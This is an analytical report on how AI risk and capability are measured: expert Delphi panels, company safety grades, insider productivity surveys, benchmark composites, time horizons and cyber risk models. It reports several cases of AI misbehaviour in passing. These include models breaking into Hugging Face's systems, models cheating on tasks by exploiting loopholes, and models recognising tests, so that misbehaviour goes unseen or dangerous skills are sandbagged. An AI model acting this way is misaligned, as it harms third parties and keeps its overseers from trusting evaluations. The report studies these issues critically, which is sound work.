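The order of these five means little, since their severity scores are almost identical. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations. Experts clearly believe mitigations would help, but the size of the benefit is hard to interpret because each expert had to imagine what the mitigations would be.

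Under business as usual, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level within five years, and the other six at least 5%. Added together, these chances give an expected total of at least 2.1 catastrophic risks. The sum is valid even if the risks are related, but it does not predict two separate disasters, because a single event involving an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped completely, there would still be nearly an 80% chance of no catastrophe. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence against the panel's estimates.

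Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose check, because an estimate of 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%.

### What three rounds can show

The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, not how much its members disagreed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, the interval implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average estimate of 21.5%. Since nobody could answer below zero, many experts must have given figures well below the average and a smaller number much higher ones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

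The experts agreed more about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. For these questions, Saeri and colleagues counted a five-point rating as a consensus if over 60% of answers matched the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The panel generally thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

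Answers in a Delphi study can converge for good reasons, such as when someone corrects an answer based on a misread definition or someone with better information persuades the others. But people may also just move towards the middle of the chart that the researchers show them. Suppose a panel's estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 24 points, and everyone then moves halfway to the average. The standard deviation falls to 12 points and the average stays at 20%, so the panel looks twice as precise without having learned anything. Any shared bias would remain.

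Ratings can also converge because experts drop out. In this study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those with unusual opinions were more likely to leave, the spread of ratings would have narrowed even if nobody changed their mind.

Disagreement that remains after three rounds is more informative than disagreement after one, because it is less likely to come from a misunderstanding. But some of it may remain only because people didn't reconsider their answers. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

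### Grades for AI companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and governance specialists graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 by the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The evidence covered 37 indicators and came from company documents, research papers, safety tests, news reports and a survey of the companies.

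Reviewers had grading scales based on absolute standards, but they decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute combined these expert ratings into a final score by averaging the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaging the six areas. Because the areas count equally, the four indicators for existential safety (avoiding disasters on the scale of human extinction) together count as much as the ten for information sharing.

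The grades use the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B− is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3, a D− is 0.7 and an F is 0. The last column of the table shows the letter closest to each company's score.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
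| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute seems to round every score down. This would explain why OpenAI, whose score is 0.02 points below a C+, gets a C in the results table, although the accompanying text gives it a C+. The institute stresses that no company got more than a C+ and that three failed. If it had rounded to the closest grade, Anthropic would have got a B− and only Mistral would have failed.

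The reliability of the scores is hard to judge because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and reports averages without a measure of how closely the reviewers agreed. It could publish the spread without naming anyone. Its comments show that reviewers disagreed at least sometimes. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported retaliation. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is too large for such disagreements to matter much, but the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is no reason to rank one above the other.

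Not every reviewer graded every area, so existential safety could look worse than the other areas just because the harshest reviewers graded it. This would not bias comparisons between companies within an area, as long as the same reviewers graded all nine companies.

A more serious problem is that the ratings may partly reflect how much companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given reviewers more to credit. The institute concedes that poor practice is difficult to tell from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

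The design also gives some credit for disclosure. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute itself organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A reader who disagrees with the statement could reasonably think a company should not lose marks for refusing to endorse it.

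### Could real break-ins test the grades?

One way to check the grades is to see which companies later have accidents. OpenAI came second of nine in the index. In July 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding out.

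This is weak evidence against the ranking, because companies differ in what their models can do and in how much the public learns about incidents. A weak model could not have broken in, however careless its developer. A company that does not monitor its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) may never learn that one has attacked somebody, and a company that does learn of an attack may not disclose it.

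Suppose company A gives its agents a million tasks, four of which lead to break-ins, and discloses all four. Company B's agents do 50,000 tasks and break in twice, but B notices only one of the break-ins. The public would know of four incidents at A and one at B, even though B's agents are ten times as likely to break in on any given task. Even with perfect disclosure, nine companies are so few that the correlation between grades and incident rates would need to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

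Rates would be fairer than raw counts, and Anthropic has published some. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checked over a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. But a stricter monitor would block more, so these rates could be used to compare companies only if their monitors were similar.

Another option is to give every company's models the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. In its tests of whether models cheat by exploiting loopholes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best when attackers hid malicious instructions in material the models were reading. Google DeepMind's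 C grade could therefore look generous or harsh, depending on the test.

Such tests check only part of what the reviewers graded. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. For example, a company could have a model that performs safely but no protection for whistleblowers.

### Asking the people who build the models

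AI companies also ask their own researchers how capable a new model is. They do this partly because a model that can do the researchers' jobs could speed up the development of more powerful models, which might leave less time to make them safe.

Developers publish some of these ratings in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. With a sample this small, as many as 17% of Anthropic's researchers could have thought otherwise, even if the company had picked the 16 at random. The same employees' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

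Larger surveys produced more striking figures. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 132 engineers and researchers said in August 2025 that they used Claude for 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that a newer model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much.

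Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure. Its author guesses, with low confidence, that the benefit was equivalent to employees working about 1.55 times as fast. He also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Both figures could be true of the same person. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her time writing code and the model makes this four times as fast, while meetings, reading and waiting for experiments take as long as before. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 15 = 55 hours, so she is only 1.8 times as fast overall. She may also use the model for extra work she would not have bothered with before, which raises her output more than it speeds up research.

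These ratings come from staff whose employer has an interest in the answers. The incentives favour a low answer to the question about replacement, because the company may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release if researchers say that a model can replace them. They favour a high answer to the question about productivity, because large reported gains help to sell the model and impress investors. Many employees also own shares in the company. None of this shows that anyone answered dishonestly, but enthusiasm for their own product could also skew the answers.

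The argument for still asking insiders is that they know the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that this requires direct evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Insiders' ratings are therefore worth collecting, but they still need checking, as did the ratings of American advisers in Vietnam, who knew their hamlets better than anyone in Saigon did.

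A little outside checking already happens. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unpublished material that included its survey questions and details of how it followed up with participants. Those details matter because if a company goes back only to people whose answers would be inconvenient, any changed answers will favour the company. Asking a random selection of participants to explain their answers would avoid this.

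### Claude rates how much Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates pieces of the company's research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

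Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages.

Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, so the index resembles a staff rating in which an employee assesses her own contribution. A model can process far more records than a manager could and apply the same instructions to each one, which should make the ratings more reliable, but the model could still consistently overrate its own contribution.

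Occasionally confusing "collaborates" with "leads" can noticeably change the result. Suppose Claude actually leads 20% of the work and collaborates on 75%, and the rater confuses the two levels one time in ten. The rater would report that Claude leads 25.5% of the work (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 75).

The February figure makes an error this large less likely. If Claude had already been collaborating on half of the work in February, the same rater would have reported that it led at least 5%, not under 1%. The increase is therefore probably real unless the rater or the records changed, which they may have. If Claude now writes more of the messages and reports that the rater reads, its role could be more visible than before, or its own account of the work could make that role sound bigger.

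The unit of measurement also affects the result. If someone splits one project into 50 small tasks, an index that counts tasks will give it 50 times as much weight, while an index that counts hours will not. A quarter of the tasks could also account for much less than a quarter of the value if people keep the difficult decisions for themselves.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Outsiders can dispute Epoch's ratings, but Epoch's researchers cannot see what happens inside Anthropic. People from outside the company could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the same records without knowing the date or Claude's rating. How closely they agreed with Claude and with each other would show how much of the 26% depends on the rater.

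Outsiders may soon have enough access to do this. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force gave leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

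### Developers misjudge their own speed

METR had already tested how well programmers can judge whether AI speeds them up. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

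Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The trial is strong evidence that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect, even just after doing the work. It is much weaker evidence about how AI affects programmers now, because it involved only 16 people working on large projects they already knew very well, and the tools have improved since.

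METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. As AI becomes more useful, trials that take it away become harder to run, and researchers may have only self-reports to rely on.

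In the first trial, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in 2026, their reported fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold. The error need not be the same for different people with better tools, but the example shows why a large self-reported gain may still be partly real.

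METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures the benefit another way, dividing the estimated time that tasks would have taken without AI by the estimated time they took with it. The estimate of time with AI is based on the messages that people typed to the AI. Because some users have agents send messages to other agents, METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found none that it had obviously misclassified as human. The time with AI is therefore fairly objective, but the time without AI is still a hypothetical estimate.

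Objective measurements can mislead too. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the same kind of projects, and its code passed the tests that human programmers had written for them in 38% of cases. Those tests checked only whether the code worked. People who reviewed the code also considered whether it was maintainable, and they found none of it ready to use because it lacked things such as documentation or adequate tests of its own.

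### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Experts on AI risk rarely find out whether they were right, but some of their forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting all kinds of events, gave probabilities on questions about AI, pandemics and other dangers. The institute later compared the forecasts with the outcomes for questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

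Superforecasters and AI specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened, and AI specialists had given 8.6%. Across this question and three others about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

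Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts in their Delphi study may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a good record, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. On these four questions, the specialists' higher probabilities were closer to the truth. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because one unexpected improvement in language models could have affected all four.

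Forecasting what AI can do is also different from forecasting the harm it will cause. Winning a gold medal in mathematics is a clear test of what a model can do, but whether a disaster happens also depends on who uses the model, what they want and whether anybody stops them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was, so picking the best forecasters from the tournament would not have settled whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists.

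## Benchmarks, composite scores and risk models for AI

Measuring what an AI model can do is easier than forecasting the harm it might cause. Researchers can give many models the same set of problems, known as a *benchmark*, and count how many each one solves. But a benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve almost everything in it, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. An old model and a new one may therefore have no informative benchmark in common.

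### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new models on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks. It uses an item response model, like the one that could score Millbrook's points, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

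| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its benchmark scores. A score of 59% on WeirdML implies a capability of about 150, and a score of 80% on ARC-AGI implies about 152. If a model has both scores and the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the combined estimate will be closer to 152, because ARC-AGI scores change more with capability at this level. For scores near 50%, an error of 10 percentage points changes the implied capability by about 5 points on WeirdML but only about 2 on ARC-AGI.

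Epoch uses a statistical procedure to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, rather than deciding the difficulties itself. If the same models do much worse on one benchmark than on another, that benchmark must be harder. A chain of benchmarks with models in common also makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version of the procedure. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

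Epoch AI scores models in arbitrary units, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to these two. It puts OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3, released four months later, at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167, the highest score at the time.

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A year of progress at this rate would take a model from 20% to about 83% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to about 43% on one like WeirdML. The same improvement could therefore look large or modest, depending on the benchmark.

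Epoch AI uses judgement mainly in choosing benchmarks. Its *FAQ* says that it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Epoch also has to choose between scores when a model has several on the same benchmark from different settings. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's capabilities, points out that Epoch uses the highest. This could favour models that people have tested more often. If a model's scores in five settings differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

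Developers can also publish only their best results, or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Uneven scores can be consistent with this, because some benchmarks are harder than others. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of 142 and scored 78% on a set of competition maths problems but 19% on FrontierMath, which is harder. The assumption fails when models have different strengths, for example if one is better at maths and another at writing. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and publishes separate scores for maths and software engineering.

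The ranking does not seem to depend much on Epoch's choices. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model, with the same slope for every task, to a different collection of results, and its ranking of 74 AI models closely followed Epoch's. Composites are rarely checked against a second set of items in this way, and the agreement is good evidence that the ECI is reliable. It is weaker evidence that the ECI is valid, because training a model for popular benchmarks could raise its position in both rankings.

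Even a perfectly accurate capability score would not measure risk. Suppose two models both have an ECI of 150. One company blocks requests for help with weapons and monitors its users, while the other lets anyone download its model and remove the safeguards. The second model is probably more dangerous, although its score is the same. A specialised model for designing viruses might be more dangerous than either, even with a much lower ECI.

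### Choices behind exact scores

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR's *time horizon* is easier to interpret because it measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the two measures as applications of the same statistical theory. The ECI lacks an interpretable unit because it is designed to combine many more benchmarks.

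In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and it succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

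Choosing a rule takes judgment, because the right one depends on what the estimate is for. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted with should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may learn more from the attempts in which it cheated. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest of the three figures is in the range it trusts.

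Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that presents problems to a model and carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies. The higher score may be more relevant to assessing danger, because a capable attacker would also build the best software they could around the model.

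Even a pass-or-fail test of code can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software problems and runs automatic tests on their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might score as low as 84%.

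OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push their scores up. The two errors could partly cancel, and nobody could tell from the total score whether they had. METR's reviewers had found the opposite fault in other tests, which passed code that was not ready to use.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

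Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will see it misbehave only 1% of the time. Running more tests would not remove this bias, because it affects them all. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which would make its capability score too low.

### Checklists for organisations

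Other composites score companies instead of models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. Each "yes" earns one point, but someone still has to judge whether a vague statement counts as disclosure. In the first edition, two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on about 85% of them.

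The December 2025 edition gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the drop does not show that the same companies became 18 points more secretive.

A high score shows that a company is open, which helps outsiders check its work. But a company that publishes alarming test results can earn the same point as one that publishes reassuring ones, and a careful company that says little will score badly. The AI Safety Index's reviewers could at least mark a company down for a bad practice it had disclosed.

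*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes a checklist for companies that use AI in their own business. These companies commonly rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5, largely by intuition. The checklist breaks these ratings down into 64 observable factors in seven categories, including data, security and dependence on suppliers. To judge the likelihood of biased decisions, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often it has caused incidents.

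As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one level to a starting rating of 1. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, the impact of a leak is at least 1 + 3 = 4, or "high". The ratings then go into a formula:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

If likelihood and impact are both rated 4 and the company's controls are rated 3, the risk is 16 × 0.4 = 6.4. Raising the control rating to 4 halves the risk to 3.2, and raising it to 5 cuts the risk to zero, however likely or harmful the accident is. The factors are meant to support only the ratings of likelihood and impact, so the control rating, which affects the result most, is still an opinion, often from staff who would like their controls to look good.

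Many of the factors also need judgement. Two assessors who agree on the number of users could still disagree about whether it is "high", or about whether a supplier is unstable. These disagreements compound when the ratings are combined. If one assessor rates likelihood and impact 3 and controls 4, while another rates them 4, 4 and 3, their risk scores are 1.8 and 6.4.

Murphy and Matthews concede that some factors affect both likelihood and impact, but say that small overlaps hardly matter in an additive score. But their formula multiplies the two ratings. Counting one extra factor in both raises the score from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4, an increase of 78%, compared with 33% if it is counted only once.

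The checklist could still be better than intuition, because it makes assessors look for evidence and write it down, and an executive can check their reasons afterwards. Breaking a judgement into parts also helped Kahneman's army interviewers. But Murphy and Matthews report no test of whether the scores predict incidents or whether different users reach the same score, and they say the framework still needs empirical validation. A company could easily test agreement by giving two teams the same documents about 30 systems and comparing their answers.

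They present the checklist partly as a response to American policy that demands objective AI. But the executive order they cite concerns ideological bias in AI outputs, so a company could satisfy it while rating its own risks entirely by intuition.

### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Risk models are meant to link what an AI model can do to the harm that follows. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out a six-step method for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The table shows where they relied on judgement.

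| Step | What they did for cyberattacks | Where judgement entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Picked nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by states | Researchers chose them with advice from four experts |
| 2. Break them down | Split each attack into factors | Researchers decided which stages to include |
| 3. Estimate risk without AI | Used past incidents and industry figures | An expert reviewed each model and suggested changes |
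| 4. Choose indicators | Picked two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench | Researchers matched a benchmark to each factor |
| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Estimated each factor at several levels of AI capability | Nine experts did one scenario, and a language model did all nine |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Ran a computer simulation | Researchers chose the shapes of the distributions |

In its simplest form, the calculation is

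expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage about doubles, to $41 million. An expert who overestimates each factor by 20% will also overestimate the total by a factor of about two.

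The two benchmarks each contain 40 tasks that test whether a model can solve security puzzles or deal with real software flaws. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They asked experts to imagine an AI that could do a particular task and every easier one, and to estimate how each factor in the attack would change. The scenario that human experts assessed, ransomware attacks on small businesses, had ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates.

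Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Fifty estimates could therefore require 200 numbers. The experts went through two rounds, with a discussion in between. Only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part.

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together, which matters because someone pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them.

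The researchers fit a curve to each range, which matters when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve's average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the fitted range runs from 10 to 90 and the most likely value is 20, the average is (10 + 4 × 20 + 90)/6 = 30. The small chance of a very high value makes the average 50% higher than the most likely value.

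### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The expected damage rose further with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Murray and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. This caution is warranted because, in the one scenario that people assessed, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

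More than three-quarters of the simulated increases in damage were also below the average. A few very high estimates can raise the average this much. If eight experts expected damage to double and the ninth expected it to rise a hundredfold, the average would be an increase of about 13 times, which none of the nine expected.

The width of an expert's range did not reliably show whether that expert was likely to be wrong. Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's should arguably be less certain and give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the other estimates for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate three times lower, an understandable slip when filling in 50 estimates twice.

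The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts and assess the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that human experts had also assessed, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, its estimate of total damage would be 97% lower. In practice, the human experts sometimes predicted increases in total damage over ten times as large as the model's.

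The two scenarios in which AI reduced the expected damage were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the language model's explanations, current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction arose because the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. If it replaced the range of 10 to 90 above with one of 15 to 25, the most likely value would still be 20, but the average would fall from 30 to 20, reducing the expected damage by a third.

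The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cybercrime because it depends on a language model that sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, even though its instructions implied that this AI could do everything the less capable one could. The risk models also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond, and they assume that attackers have full access to the AI, which inflates the estimated damage if a company's safeguards work.

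### Can anyone check a risk model?

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing whether a capability exists, but poor measures of how likely people are to use it or how much harm that would cause. Participants also worried about developers gaming benchmarks and about models recognising when they are being tested.

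Three of the paper's authors had worked on the cyber study, which treats capabilities as only a source of risk. Both groups therefore agree that a benchmark score needs something to connect it to harm. It is unclear how much the experts who make this connection know. Jackson and colleagues see the heavy use of expert estimates partly as a way to compensate for tests that fail to capture real conditions, and warn that it can shift the uncertainty onto people's opinions. Even if the benchmark scores are exact, the final figure can be no more accurate than the experts' guesses about what those scores mean for criminals.

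Related factors are also a problem. If an attack has three stages and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time when the stages are independent, but 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. AI makes some dependence likely, because a model that is good at one stage is often good at the others. In the cyber study, experts were asked to estimate the chance of each stage given success at the previous one, which helps if they can keep such conditions in mind. Ten factors form 45 pairs, too many for experts to estimate every connection.

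Using a language model as the expert is a further problem because AI systems are then helping to assess systems of their own kind. Jackson and colleagues do not reject the practice, because human experts are scarce and expensive, but they want people to oversee it and test its accuracy. Claude's agreement with nine people on the probabilities shows that it can imitate their judgement, which may itself be wrong.

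Modelers usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. There are no outcomes to compare for catastrophes caused by AI. Cybercrime records are poor because attackers hide their failures and victims often hide their losses, and the records rarely show whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary crime, it will also be harder to know how much damage there would have been without it.

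Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Modellers can vary each uncertain estimate to see whether the conclusion changes, or build several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one defence would prevent more of it than another, which could help a government with a limited budget choose between them. This agreement would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same benchmarks and the same language model for their estimates.

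The best argument for putting numbers on these risks is that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its makers will know there is a discrepancy to explain. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to refute. Numerical predictions are easiest to test when the predicted effect is large, because a tenfold rise should be visible even in poor records, while a 30% rise could be mistaken for ordinary year-to-year variation.
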